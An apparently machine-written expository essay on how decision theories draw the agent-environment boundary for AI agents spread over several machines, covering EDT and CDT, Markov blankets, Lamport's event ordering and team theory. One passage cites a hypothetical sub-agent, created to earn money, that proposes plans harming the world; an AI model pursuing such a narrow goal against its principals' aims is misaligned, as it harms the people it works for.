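# AI agents spread over many machines and the boundary between agent and environment

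## Why decision theories need a boundary, and how distribution disturbs it

A decision theory is a general rule for choosing the best action available to an agent, given the agent's beliefs and values. To apply any of the main theories, one takes a model of the world, supposes in turn that the agent performs each available action, and compares how good the outcomes are. The model must therefore specify where the agent ends and the rest of the world begins (the agent-environment boundary), and which part of the world is the agent's action. Most writers take both for granted when the agent is a card player or a program on one computer.

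A distributed agent makes the boundary between agent and environment harder to take for granted. Such an agent is a system that spreads its sensing, computing and acting over several machines but might still count as one decision-maker, such as a trading program that runs in three data centres. One can model it as one agent with many outputs or as many agents with a common design, and the choice can change which action appears best. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions this difficulty only in part of a sentence.

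### Agent and environment as separate systems

The textbook picture contains two systems with a narrow channel between them. Arbital's *Cartesian agent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the usual formal version: two Turing machines (idealised computers), one for the agent and one for the environment. The agent machine receives sensory information and puts out motor commands; the environment machine takes in those commands and computes what the agent senses next. *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (2022) writes much the same arrangement as two functions:

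env: E × A → E × O

agent: O × M → A × M

Here E is the state of the environment, M the agent's memory, A the action and O the observation. At each step, the environment turns its state and the agent's action into a new state and an observation, and the agent turns that observation and its memory into a new action and an updated memory. This notation separates the agent from the environment, since M belongs to the agent, E belongs to the environment, and only A and O pass between them. The agent can then choose well by trying out different inputs to a function that it is not part of.

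In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call agents of this sort dualistic and illustrate them with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Their theoretical example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, but no computer could run AIXI itself, so the agent is computationally more powerful than any environment it considers.

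Physical agents are not like this. In Arbital's example, a person drops an anvil on her own head, which destroys the thing that does the observing rather than merely giving her an observation of an anvil. Demski and Garrabrant's counterpart to Alexei is Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. They list four features of such embedded agents: they lack well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and modify themselves, and they are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. These features interact. An environment much larger than the agent may contain other copies of it, and Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent then no longer has clean channels.

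### Evaluating an action in a causal graph

Decision theorists often replace the two functions with a causal graph, which can represent an agent that is inside its world. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second, and where no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a small example. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency (K). The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana (B) and tends to give her a migraine (M), and the banana has no effect on the migraine:

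B ← K → M

She has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. A banana is worth 1 unit to her and a migraine is worth -20. She cannot tell whether she has the deficiency. Should she eat the banana?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an action by conditioning on it, as one would after learning that it had been taken. Eating a banana is evidence that she has the deficiency, so the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats one and about 0.12 given that she does not. Expected utility is roughly −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining, so EDT in its simple form recommends abstaining.

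Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action only by what it causes. Its graphical version uses an intervention, written do(B = 1), which sets B to 1 and cuts the arrow from K into B. The intervention can change the probabilities only of variables downstream of B. The chance of a migraine therefore stays at 0.26 whether or not she eats the banana. Her expected utility is −4.2 if she eats it and −5.2 if she doesn't, so CDT recommends eating it.

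Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) formalise evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. EDT picks the action a that maximises E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a), and CDT picks the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x). Here V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and ACT is the variable that stands for its action. The formulas differ only in the do operator, and both contain ACT, so someone must decide which variable stands for the agent's action before either rule can be applied.

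Cheryl's graph involves an unstated decision of this kind. The potassium deficiency is a state of her own body, yet the calculation treats it as a circumstance she faces, like the weather. "Cheryl" here means roughly the part of her that is deliberating, which is narrower than the whole person. The encyclopedia entry adds that if she believes her deliberate choice breaks the link from K to B, her conditional probabilities change to match and the two theories agree. Whether EDT and CDT disagree therefore depends partly on how she pictures her own place in the graph.

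Not every causal decision theorist accepts the graphical version. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, argues that it has three problems, and that fixing them leads more or less back to the older theories of David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. Those theories don't use the do operator, but they still need the boundary, because both start from a given agent with given acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Skyrms divides the world into factors that the agent's act may influence and factors that it may not, and Lewis uses hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on its present acts.

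### The action as a single node

Soares and Fallenstein object that the graphical version of CDT requires the agent's action to be a single node on which to intervene, and an accurate description of a computer contains no such node. It contains transistors, and what people call the action is the combined behavior of a great many of them. CDT is therefore, in their word, "underspecified" until someone explains how to get from the detailed model to one with an action node. They grant that one can probably draw a line around some part of the model and label it the agent's action, but say this may become quite difficult where the boundary between agent and environment blurs, as in "scenarios where the agent distributes itself across multiple machines".

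They do not explain why several machines should be worse than one. A plausible reason is that a single computer usually has only a few places where results leave it, such as a cable to a motor. Its internal activity can affect the outside mainly through those exits, so a modeller loses little by treating everything upstream of them as one unit. Two computers on a network have no such common exit. A message from one to the other leaves a machine, as an action would, but it may also be a step in a single computation, like a thought. If the boundary encloses both machines, the message is internal, but if it encloses only the sender, the message is an action by the sender and an observation for the receiver.

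Lumping an agent's workings into one action node can lose relevant detail even on one machine. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. The heat comes from the transistors, which a model with one node for the action leaves out. They think a graph could probably capture such cases, but say it is not yet obvious how.

The boundary can also shift without anyone planning it. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, for example, used a genetic algorithm (a search that breeds and selects candidate designs) on real hardware. On a simulated circuit board, the algorithm would have evolved an oscillating circuit, but on the real one it turned the motherboard's circuit tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. Someone listing the system's inputs beforehand would probably have left out those computers.

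All this points to a problem but falls well short of a theory of it. Soares and Fallenstein say that identifying the available actions is not the focus of their paper. They take the set of actions as given and study how to evaluate each one. Near the end, they return to how to find the action node and list it among the problems that would remain open even for someone satisfied with causal reasoning.

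### A two-machine agent

Suppose two machines, A and B, stand at opposite ends of a loaded tray, and each chooses either to lift or to hold. If both lift, the tray reaches its shelf, which is worth 2. If both hold, the tray stays where it is, which is worth 1. If only one lifts, the load slides off, which is worth 0. Both machines aim to maximize the same value, so they have no conflict of interest.

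In the causal graph, X_A and X_B are the two machines' outputs, and U is the value of the result. Each output has an arrow to U and an arrow from its machine's sensor readings, S_A or S_B. If the machines run the same program, a variable P represents that program and has an arrow to each output. There is an arrow between X_A and X_B only if one machine can send a message before the other acts.

Suppose machine A counts as the agent and B as part of its environment, and A's model assigns a probability of 0.25 to B lifting. The expected value is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 under do(X_A = lift) and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 under do(X_A = hold), so A should hold. This is a machine-level decision, because it varies only one machine's output. If the pair counts as the agent instead, the decision is a joint decision. Its options are the four combinations of outputs, and the best is do(X_A = lift, X_B = lift), which yields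 2. The two calculations use the same graph, utilities and decision theory, and differ only in where the boundary is drawn.

How natural the joint reading is depends on how the work is divided, and "distributed" covers at least four arrangements.

**One computation split over chips.** The program may be too large for either machine, so each does part of the calculation and neither has an answer until they exchange intermediate results. X_A and X_B are then two readings of a single result. The case for treating the machines as one agent taking one action is strongest here, and it weakens mainly when hardware or the connection fails.

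**Identical copies.** Each machine may instead hold the whole program and be able to decide alone. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two copies of Emmy as robots with the same source code and experiences, and ask whether one of them should act as though her decision controlled both. They say the answer depends on where she draws the boundary around herself. Soares and Fallenstein's version is a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical deterministic agents that cannot communicate. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Their actions must match, although neither causes the other. Unlike the machines at the tray, each copy in this game cares only about its own payoff, so sharing a program does not by itself give agents a common goal.

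**Specialised parts.** The machines may each do a different part of the agent's work. A standard design in reinforcement learning (training by reward) has an actor, which selects actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) discusses this case and the hypothesis, from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), that the two parts form a single agent when the system is modelled in less detail. Applying a graphical test designed for single agents to the actor and the critic separately reveals no incentive for either to manipulate the state of the world. Intuitively, the system as a whole does have such an incentive, and treating it as a single agent explains why.

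A main process on machine A may launch a helper on machine B and hand it part of the task. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants to save the world, needs money to do it, and creates a sub-agent whose only goal is to earn that money. Because their goals differ, the sub-agent may propose plans that bring in more money but harm the world. They add that a sufficiently rich search can produce such sub-agents by accident. Launching the helper was plainly an act of the main process, but it is much less clear whether what the helper does afterwards is a further act of the same agent or a consequence in its environment.

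The arrangements mix, since a main process can launch helpers that run copies of its own program.

### Membership, action and dependence

Describing an AI agent as spread over many machines raises three separate questions: which variables belong to the agent, which variable is its action, and what else changes when the action changes.

Modellers mostly stipulate which parts of a system belong to the agent. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of small simulated creatures, uses "agent" for a set of nodes fixed in advance, and concedes that a more fundamental account would need a way to find out which nodes in a larger system make up the agent. Kenton and colleagues make a similar complaint about safety research: the modeller often just assumes the causal model, and a wrong model can lead to a wrong safety analysis. One candidate for a principled boundary is the Markov blanket,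 a set of variables whose values, once known, make everything inside the blanket statistically independent of everything outside it.

Deciding which machines belong to the agent does not determine what counts as its action. If both machines at the tray belong to the agent, its action might still be X_A, X_B, or the pair. Formal work on several agents tends to stipulate the answer. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) adds to the causal model a function that assigns each action variable to an agent, and allows only one action per agent. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) also gives each agent exactly one variable, though it notes that an agent could in principle control several.

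The pair of choices may not qualify as a single action. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory reports a view on which utility maximisation applies only to options under the agent's direct control, meaning those it can adopt at will and immediately. The entry uses this to exclude sequences of choices, which an agent can carry out only one choice at a time. The same doubt applies to machines in different places. "Both lift" looks like an option if A and B can act as a unit, but if an instruction from A may fail to reach B, it looks more like a plan that B may not carry out.

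The remaining question is what else changes. EDT and CDT answer it differently, and it is the subject of Soares and Fallenstein's paper. Suppose the machines are identical copies with identical sensor readings, and A decides alone. EDT conditions on A's action, and if A lifts then B does too, so lifting is worth 2 and holding is worth 1. Under CDT, intervening on X_A doesn't change B's probability of lifting, and if that probability is 0.25, A should still hold. (Functional decision theory, FDT, instead varies the output of the program both machines run, so both outputs change together.) According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the theories cannot disagree if the action causes every correlation between it and other variables, leaving aside its link to the decision procedure itself. Copies that decide separately violate this condition, because their outputs match without either causing the other.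 If the pair is treated as the action, however, X_B is no longer an outside variable correlated with X_A, and EDT and CDT both recommend that the machines lift.

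## Drawing the boundary in a causal graph

To treat the two machines at the tray as one agent, a modeller needs a way to specify which variables belong to the pair. The two functions in the textbook picture do not provide one, because they require agent and environment to update together, once per step, and machines on a network do not share a sequence of steps.

johnswentworth (2022), in *Against Time in Agent Models*, starts from this difficulty. The author is John Wentworth, who works on theories of agency, and he borrows his solution from the programming of distributed systems. He drops the common clock and describes agent and environment together as one graph of local computations. The agent is then whatever part of the graph one carves off.

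### Parallel processes without a common clock

Wentworth's example comes from ordinary database work. A database field holds the word "foo", and a cache (a quickly accessible copy) ought to match it. Process 1 overwrites the field with "bar" and then writes "bar" to the cache. Process 2 reads the field and then writes what it read to the cache. Each process performs its own two steps in order, but nothing fixes how the steps of one fall among the steps of the other. That leaves six possible orders. Five of them end with "bar" in both places, and one goes wrong:

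1. Process 2 reads "foo".
2. Process 1 writes "bar" to the field.
3. Process 1 writes "bar" to the cache.
4. Process 2 writes "foo" to the cache.

Wentworth argues that no single timeline can represent these processes. Process 1's first step has no fixed order relative to process 2's first step, so a timeline can at best put them at the same moment. The same is true of process 1's second step and process 2's first. But then both steps of process 1 fall at the same moment, although the first definitely comes before the second.

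What remains is a partial order, in which some pairs of events have a definite sequence and others have none. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined such an order for computer networks. Event a "happened before" event b in any of these cases:

- a and b belong to the same process, and a comes first.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is its receipt.
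- A chain of such links leads from a to b.

If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent. Lamport interprets "a happened before b" causally, to mean that a could affect b. According to his later note, the paper grew out of a memo by Paul Johnson and Bob Thomas on maintaining duplicate databases, a problem close to that of the cache.

A partial order of events can always be extended to a full sequence. Lamport does this by giving each process a counter, sorting events by their counts and breaking ties with an arbitrary ranking of the processes. However, different counters produce different sequences, and only the partial order follows from the events themselves. Engineers use protocols to get machines that must act together to agree on one sequence, but that sequence does not show which event influenced which.

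Lamport adds that a single computer can count as a distributed system, with its processor, memory and input-output channels as separate processes. He calls a system distributed if messages take an appreciable time compared with the time between events in a single process, so the difference between one machine and many is partly a matter of degree.

Wentworth treats a physical agent and its environment as regions of one directed acyclic graph whose nodes are local computations, because both consist of parts spread out in space. Lamport's order limits where the graph's arrows can point, since an event can influence only events that it happened before. But the order doesn't determine which arrows exist, because a step in a process may have no effect on the next one. The modeller has to find out which of the possible influences are actual.

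### The blanket around two machines

Wentworth calls the interface between agent and environment a Markov blanket, a term that Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. He grants that this is "not-quite-right" but thinks it a good place to start. Let Z be the set of variables inside, B the blanket, and S everything else. The independence that defines a blanket is then

p(z | b, s) = p(z | b)

To find a blanket in a causal graph, one takes the parents of Z (the variables with an arrow into it), the children of Z (the variables that receive an arrow from it), and the children's other parents:

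mb(Z) = pa(Z) ∪ ch(Z) ∪ copa(Z)

leaving out anything that already belongs to Z.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) uses a burglar alarm to explain why a variable's blanket includes the other parents of its children. The alarm responds to movement and also to power surges, which are unrelated to each other. Once the alarm has gone off, though, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely. The surge therefore belongs to the blanket of the movement variable, together with the alarm and the two things that might have moved, a burglar and a cat.

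Now take machines A and B at the tray. Let C_A and C_B stand for the computations inside them, and suppose A can send B a message M over a private cable. As before, S_A and S_B are the sensor readings, X_A and X_B the outputs, and U the value of the result:

S_A → C_A → X_A → U

C_A → M → C_B

S_B → C_B → X_B → U

The blanket depends on what one puts inside it.

| Inside | Blanket |
|---|---|
| C_A | S_A, M, X_A |
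| C_B | S_B, M, X_B |
| C_A, M, C_B | S_A, S_B, X_A, X_B |
| S_A, C_A, X_A | M, U, X_B |

M is in the blanket of each machine taken alone but not in the blanket of the pair. The pair's blanket consists of exactly the two sensors and two outputs that an engineer would list as the pair's connections with the world. In the last row, where A's sensor and output count as parts of A, B's output is in A's blanket even though no arrow connects the two outputs. This is because both outputs affect the tray, just as the surge and the movement both affect the alarm.

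Suppose next that the cable also carries other people's traffic, N. What B receives, M′, now depends on both M and N, because a busy line delays or loses messages. What the other users receive, N′, depends on M for the same reason. If C_A, M, M′ and C_B are inside, the blanket becomes S_A, S_B, X_A, X_B, N and N′. The other users' traffic is now something like an observation that A and B receive, and the messages between A and B are something like an action on the other users.

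Shared memory makes the boundary harder to draw. Suppose A leaves its message in a memory cell K that an outside process can read and write. If K is inside the boundary, the blanket includes what the outside process writes to K, what it reads from K, and anything else that affects the reading, such as the timing of the read. If K is outside, the blanket still includes the outside process's writes, along with K itself. This second blanket is smaller, but it makes the pair's working memory part of their environment.

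### Reads and writes in no fixed order

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Leon Lang objected that causal models do not fit the database example. In the usual formalism, a variable depends on its parents and on noise that is independent of everything else in the model. What process 2 reads depends on when it reads, and that timing is neither a parent nor independent noise. Lang added that if nodes in the agent and nodes in the environment can read each other, one cannot easily screen off the agent from the environment. He later edited the comment to say that he had probably misunderstood, and that Wentworth does intend a model with independent noise but does not explain how to build one.

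We can easily build one for the database by adding a variable T for the order of the four steps. Process 2's reading then depends on the field's original content, on process 1's write and on T, and the final content of the cache depends on T and on what each process wrote. This makes the noise independent again, but it also makes the blanket larger. T affects the reading directly, so any boundary around process 2 must include T. It must also include every process that might have written to the field, even in runs where that process wrote too late to affect the reading.

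This repair fails if both processes read the field and then write to it. Each process's read may then depend on the other's write, so the arrows form a cycle, which a causal graph cannot contain. Using a separate variable for the field's content after each operation removes the cycle, as long as the memory handles one operation at a time.

Real processors may not do even that, as another commenter, Ramana Kumar, pointed out. Suppose memory cells X and Y both start at 0. One program writes 1 to X and then reads Y, while the other writes 1 to Y and then reads X. On some hardware both programs can read 0. No order of the four steps allows this, because each program writes before it reads and would also have to read before the other writes, so the steps would form a loop. According to Kumar, this happens because a read or a write involves more than one event in the hardware. A graph has to distinguish,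 for example, when a processor issues a write from when other processors can see it.

Lang's objection is therefore serious for graphs whose nodes are reads and writes, but much weaker for graphs of finer events, which Maxwell Clarke recommended in the same discussion. A boundary around whole programs may fail to screen anything off even when a boundary through the hardware's events succeeds. But few decision-makers could use the finer graph's description of the two machines.

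### Too many blankets, and blankets that move

Any set of variables has a blanket, even when there is no good reason to group them. The graph of the two machines with the private cable has eight variables, so there are 254 ways to put some but not all of them inside the boundary. One of those sets contains only A's sensor and B's output.

This problem also came up in the comments, where a reader called Gurkenglas asked Wentworth how to draw a boundary around the "smart accounts" on a prediction market. Wentworth answered that plain Markov blankets should work, and that the difficulty is knowing which blanket to use. Gurkenglas replied that he did not expect a single best guess at the blanket to work well. On Wentworth's account, then, being a Markov blanket is necessary but not sufficient for being an agent's boundary.

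Beck and Ramstead (2025) make the same concession in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, although they work in the tradition that relies most heavily on blankets. They write that a blanket indicates one possible division of a system into two interacting subsystems "and nothing else". The sensors and outputs of the two machines separate the pair from the tray, but this division is symmetric, so the blanket gives no reason to call one side rather than the other the agent. The number of possible blankets also grows so fast with the number of parts that finding the right one is, in general, computationally intractable even when nothing moves.

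Suppose an operator in a data centre moves a running process from machine A to machine C. If C_A stands for whatever machine A computes, the variable remains in the graph but no longer has anything to do with the agent. If it stands for the process wherever it runs, it still represents the agent after the move, but its arrows now connect it to different sensors, cables and neighbours. If the operator instead starts a second copy on machine C and leaves the first running, one can compute a blanket for the original, for the copy or for both together, and the definition gives no reason to choose one over the others.

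Beck and Ramstead offer a method for finding boundaries that move. They say much of the earlier work assumed a blanket made of fixed components, which seemed to exclude flames, travelling waves and living creatures, whose matter is always changing. Their algorithm labels every small component at every moment as inside, boundary or environment. A component's label can change over time, but it cannot change from environment to inside without first being boundary. The algorithm also fits three groups of large-scale variables, one for each region, and allows the inside and the environment to influence each other only through the boundary. It looks for a labelling that satisfies these rules and makes the behaviour of the whole system simple to describe.

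One test of the new algorithm used a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which five hanging balls pass a swing from one end to the other. An older method with fixed blankets always found a single object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on. In its second most common answer, the still balls in the middle were the boundary, the ball on one side was the object, and the ball on the other side was its environment. Both answers match ways people see the toy, but they are different boundaries for the same motion. On a simulated burning fuse, the algorithm usually produced a label that travelled with the flame. Sometimes it labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object, though such answers scored worse.

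This partly addresses the case of the migrating process. A machine that receives the process's memory could pass from environment to boundary to inside, and since Beck and Ramstead do not require a blanket to be connected, two distant machines could form one object. However, none of their four test systems was a computer network. The method also selects objects that can be described compactly, which can include a flame as well as a robot, so someone looking for agents would need a further test, such as whether intervening on the object's incentives changes its behaviour. Beck and Ramstead disclaim any "metaphysical significance" for the objects their algorithm labels.

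### Whether a blanket is a real boundary

Some writers have treated the Markov blanket as the actual edge of an organism or a mind. Much of the interest in blankets comes from the free energy principle, a framework developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. It holds that living systems persist by minimising a quantity that sets an upper limit on how surprising their sensory input can be. In this literature, the blanket consists of sensory states, through which the world affects the system, and active states, through which the system affects the world.

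Bruineberg and colleagues argue that this literature conflates two ideas. Statisticians use a "Pearl blanket" as a tool for inference, to identify which variables are worth looking at. A "Friston blanket" is a physical boundary between an agent and its world. The mathematics that justifies Pearl blankets does not by itself establish that such a physical boundary exists.

Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and the patient's own motor command can both activate the same spinal neurons, which move the leg. If the motor command is inside the boundary, the patient's blanket includes the spinal neurons, which are the command's child, and the doctor's hammer, which is that child's other parent. Moving the spinal neurons inside as well doesn't solve the problem, because the blanket then includes the leg's movement and anything else that might have moved the leg, such as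 a kick from a passer-by. Machine B's output was on machine A's blanket for the same reason. Leaving out the other parents would avoid this, but the set would no longer be a Markov blanket and the mathematics would no longer support it.

They also argue that a blanket depends on the model. The hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spinal neurons. If a more detailed graph includes these steps, the hammer is no longer part of the blanket. Since one can nearly always add a closer cause, they conclude that nobody can find where a system ends simply by detecting a blanket. The choice of model matters for computers too. Lamport remarks in a footnote that receiving a message might mean setting a single bit or running a whole subroutine, and that the choice affects the order of events.

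The replies to Bruineberg and colleagues disagree with each other. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to slide from a useful model to a claim about what exists, but think a sharp distinction hides a continuum between the two. *There is no “inference within a model”* is more pessimistic than the original article, and argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling where minds end. For distributed agents, the boundary's dependence on the model is a more damaging criticism than the intrusion of the hammer. A modeller could put up with an oddly shaped boundary, but it is harder to accept that an agent ends at a boundary that shifts whenever someone adds a router to the diagram.

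A separate criticism concerns the meaning of "blanket". *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) identifies two definitions in Friston's publications. The first requires that inside and outside have no direct influence on each other. The second requires that they be statistically independent in the long run, given the present state of the interface. Biehl and colleagues prove by counterexample that neither condition implies the other.

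The first can hold without the second. Suppose a server and its users interact only through a screen, and both remember what it showed yesterday. Someone who knows only what the screen shows now could still learn about the server's memory by asking the users, so the two are not independent given the present screen. They would be independent given the screen's entire history, provided that each part of the interface takes direct influence from only one side. Beck and Ramstead accordingly define their blankets over whole histories. This seems the right choice for agents with memory, but it makes the boundary a long record of traffic instead of a set of ports.

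Biehl and colleagues also show that a central lemma of the free energy principle fails when taken at face value, and they conclude that there isn't enough support for interpreting internal states as beliefs about the outside. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of the observations are correct but that "none confound" the principle. The dispute is mainly about whether things with blankets behave as though they were making inferences. A modeller who only wants to divide a graph doesn't need to take a side, but still has to say which definition of a blanket they are using.

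### Heat, power and other unofficial outputs

Soares and Fallenstein's agent that might overheat raises a different problem. If we add a variable H for the temperature of the room, with an arrow from C_A, then H is a child of C_A and belongs on A's blanket, although no designer would list it among the machine's outputs. H's other parents, such as the air conditioning, the machines in the next rack and perhaps the weather, also join the blanket. The same applies to power if other machines draw on the same limited supply.

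A decision may not take the heat into account even when the heat is on the blanket. Suppose that working out how to lift the tray makes machine A burn out half the time, that a burnt-out machine reduces the result by 3, and that holding takes hardly any computation. If both machines lift, the average result is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the 1 they get by holding. Evaluating the options by intervening on the outputs gives the opposite ranking. The intervention do(X_A = lift, X_B = lift) cuts the arrow from C_A to X_A, but the heat comes from C_A, so the probability of burning out, q, is the same for both options. Lifting then gives 2 − 3q and holding gives 1 − 3q, so lifting ranks higher for every value of q.

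One could intervene on C_A instead, and the heat would then change with the choice. But C_A is the agent's deliberation, so the agent would have to treat the amount it thinks as part of its choice, and would need a model of its own computation detailed enough to predict the heat.

Every computer warms its surroundings, so a blanket made only of official ports is at best approximate. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a commentary defending the free energy principle, describes "soft blankets" that allow some leakage. An index measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket, with zero for a perfect one. The index suits computers because one that leaks a little heat can have a low index and still have a boundary. The commentary also reports that blankets become almost certain to exist as systems gain dimensions. This answers critics who say that some interesting systems have no blankets.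 But nearly every large system would then contain some, which makes looking for blankets a poor way to find agents.

### Actions as what reaches a distant target

Wentworth's later idea, optimization at a distance, defines actions without relying on one exact boundary. He had noticed that many tiny interactions, such as air molecules bumping into hair, cross a boundary around a human body, and nobody would call them actions or observations. It is also unclear which boundary to use, since a driver may identify with the car. And one can draw a boundary around a rock, call whatever crosses it the rock's actions, and say the rock optimizes for doing exactly what it does.

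His answer is to consider only agents that optimize something far away from themselves. Two regions of a causal graph are far apart if many layers of variables lie between them. Most details of what happens in one region are lost on the way to the other. By a result Wentworth calls the Telephone Theorem, the two regions typically interact only through a fairly small summary, which is the information that survives every layer. He proposes to count the part of the summary that travels outwards from the agent as its actions and the part that travels inwards as its observations.

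This helps with agents spread over many machines because the summary changes little if the boundary moves out by a layer or two, so it may not matter whether the network cards or the cables count as part of the agent. Wentworth compares such an agent to a phased array, a field of small antennas that a single controller times so that their waves add up to one beam. From far away, one can detect only the beam. In the tray example, the timing of each packet between A and B soon stops mattering, but whether the tray reached its shelf may still matter the next day.

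This approach also handles the overheating machine better. Warmth that disperses through the building doesn't reach the target, so it drops out of the summary. If the machine burns out and cannot move tomorrow's tray, that effect does reach the target, so it counts as part of what the agent did even though it never passed through an output port.

Wentworth himself raised the objection that distance adds nothing, since one can use dynamic programming to work backwards through the layers from a distant goal to an equivalent goal for the agent's immediate actions. He replied that any system that optimizes something distant also optimizes something nearby, but not the reverse, since the rock optimizes only what is nearby. He acknowledged that he had not yet shown that some systems optimize at a distance and others do not.

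A modeller must also choose the target first, and different targets give different actions. If the target is the tray, the action is roughly that both machines lift. If the target is the city's electricity supply, the action is the power they draw, and the tray hardly matters. The summary also doesn't provide the action node that causal decision theory requires. "The tray is on its shelf" could be true because A and B lifted it or because a passer-by did, so to intervene on that fact, the modeller would still have to specify which variables to change in which machines.

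## When each machine decides and the others count as environment

The easiest way to specify which variables an intervention should change is to consider one machine at a time, as in the machine-level decision at the tray. An engineer who gives each machine its own copy of a planner gets this arrangement without thinking about boundaries. It often works well, but machines can still do badly under it even when they have exactly the same goal.

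### One goal and two ways to agree

Suppose machines A and B each choose X or Y and cannot exchange messages. If both choose X, the system they belong to earns 10. If both choose Y, it earns 6, and if they choose differently, it earns nothing. Both machines aim to maximise the system's earnings.

Let p be the probability that machine A assigns to B choosing Y. If A uses CDT, it values X at 10(1 − p) and Y at 6p, so it chooses Y whenever p is above 0.625. At p = 0.7, for example, X is worth 3 and Y is worth 4.2. If B assigns the same probability to A choosing Y, both choose Y and the system earns 6. A joint decision picks X for both machines, which earns 10.

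Experience may not correct this. Suppose the machines play many rounds, and each estimates the other's habits from what it has seen. If both start at p = 0.7, they both choose Y, and every round gives each more evidence that the other chooses Y. If both start at p = 0.6, the same happens with X. The small difference in starting beliefs leads to a loss of 4 in every round.

A defender of CDT can fairly say that A makes no mistake here. B does choose Y, and if A alone switched to X, the system would earn nothing. A's calculation correctly answers what A should do, given what B will probably do. The system loses the 4 because neither machine's calculation includes the option of changing both outputs. Only something that controls both outputs has that option, such as the engineer who installs the programs, or the two machines if they can act as a unit. The goals are the same whether the agent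 is each machine or the pair, so the loss comes from treating each machine as a separate agent.

One might reply that sensible machines would expect each other to choose X, since both can see that it pays more. But B has a reason to choose X only if it expects A to choose X, and A's reason depends in the same way on B. The argument has to assume the expectation it is meant to justify. CDT takes the machine's beliefs as given, so it cannot supply that expectation either. (If the machines run identical programs, there is a further argument for X, which treats the program as the thing that decides.)

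### When separately optimal choices are jointly optimal

Economists have studied this gap since the 1950s under the name of team theory. An early statement is *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955), a discussion paper published in a statistics journal in 1962. A team is a group of decision-makers who want the same thing but have different information. The task is to choose in advance a rule for each member that specifies what it does for each thing it might observe.

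Team theorists usually speak of costs to minimise. Write γ_i for member i's rule, γ for the whole set of rules, and J(γ) for the expected cost. A set of rules γ* is person-by-person optimal if no member can lower the cost by changing only its own rule:

J(γ*) ≤ J(γ_1*, …, γ_i, …, γ_n*) for every member i and every alternative rule γ_i

A set of rules γ* is team-optimal if J(γ*) ≤ J(γ) for every possible set of rules γ. A team-optimal set is always person-by-person optimal, because otherwise some member could improve the result by changing only its own rule. The converse is false. In the example above, "both choose Y" is person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal. The example also has a third person-by-person optimum, in which each machine chooses Y at random with probability 0.625. Neither machine can do better by changing only its own behaviour, but the system earns only 3.75 on average.

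Under some conditions, rules that no small change by a single member can improve are also optimal for the whole team. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues credit Radner's 1962 paper with showing this for a class of static teams, meaning teams in which no member's action affects what another member observes. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) gives a modern version, in which the members choose real numbers (or lists of them) and the cost is a convex and continuously differentiable function of their choices. Convexity means that a plan halfway between two others never costs more than their average, so any local minimum is also a global one. Differentiability rules out sharp creases. The result also requires some technical conditions.

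The tray shows why both properties matter. Let each machine now set the height of its own end, a for A and b for B, with the shelf at height 10. Suppose the cost is

(a − b)² + (10 − a)² + (10 − b)²

so that the system pays for tilting the tray and for missing the shelf. For any given b, A's best height is (b + 10)/2. If both ends start at 0 and the machines take turns, A moves to 5, B to 7.5, A to 8.75, and so on towards 10. They approach the joint optimum although neither of them ever considers moving both ends.

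Now replace the squares with absolute differences and make tilting more expensive:

3|a − b| + |10 − a| + |10 − b|

With both ends at 0, the cost is 20. If A raises its end by 1, it saves 1 on distance but adds 3 for the tilt, and the same is true of B. So neither machine moves, even though raising both ends to 10 would reduce the cost to zero. This function is also convex, but it has a crease along the line a = b, and the machines are stuck there.

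The choice between X and Y is further from Radner's conditions, because there are no options between the two. Letting the machines randomise does not satisfy the conditions either. If x and y are the probabilities that A and B choose X, the expected payoff is 10xy + 6(1 − x)(1 − y), which is saddle-shaped, with one high corner worth 10 and another worth 6.

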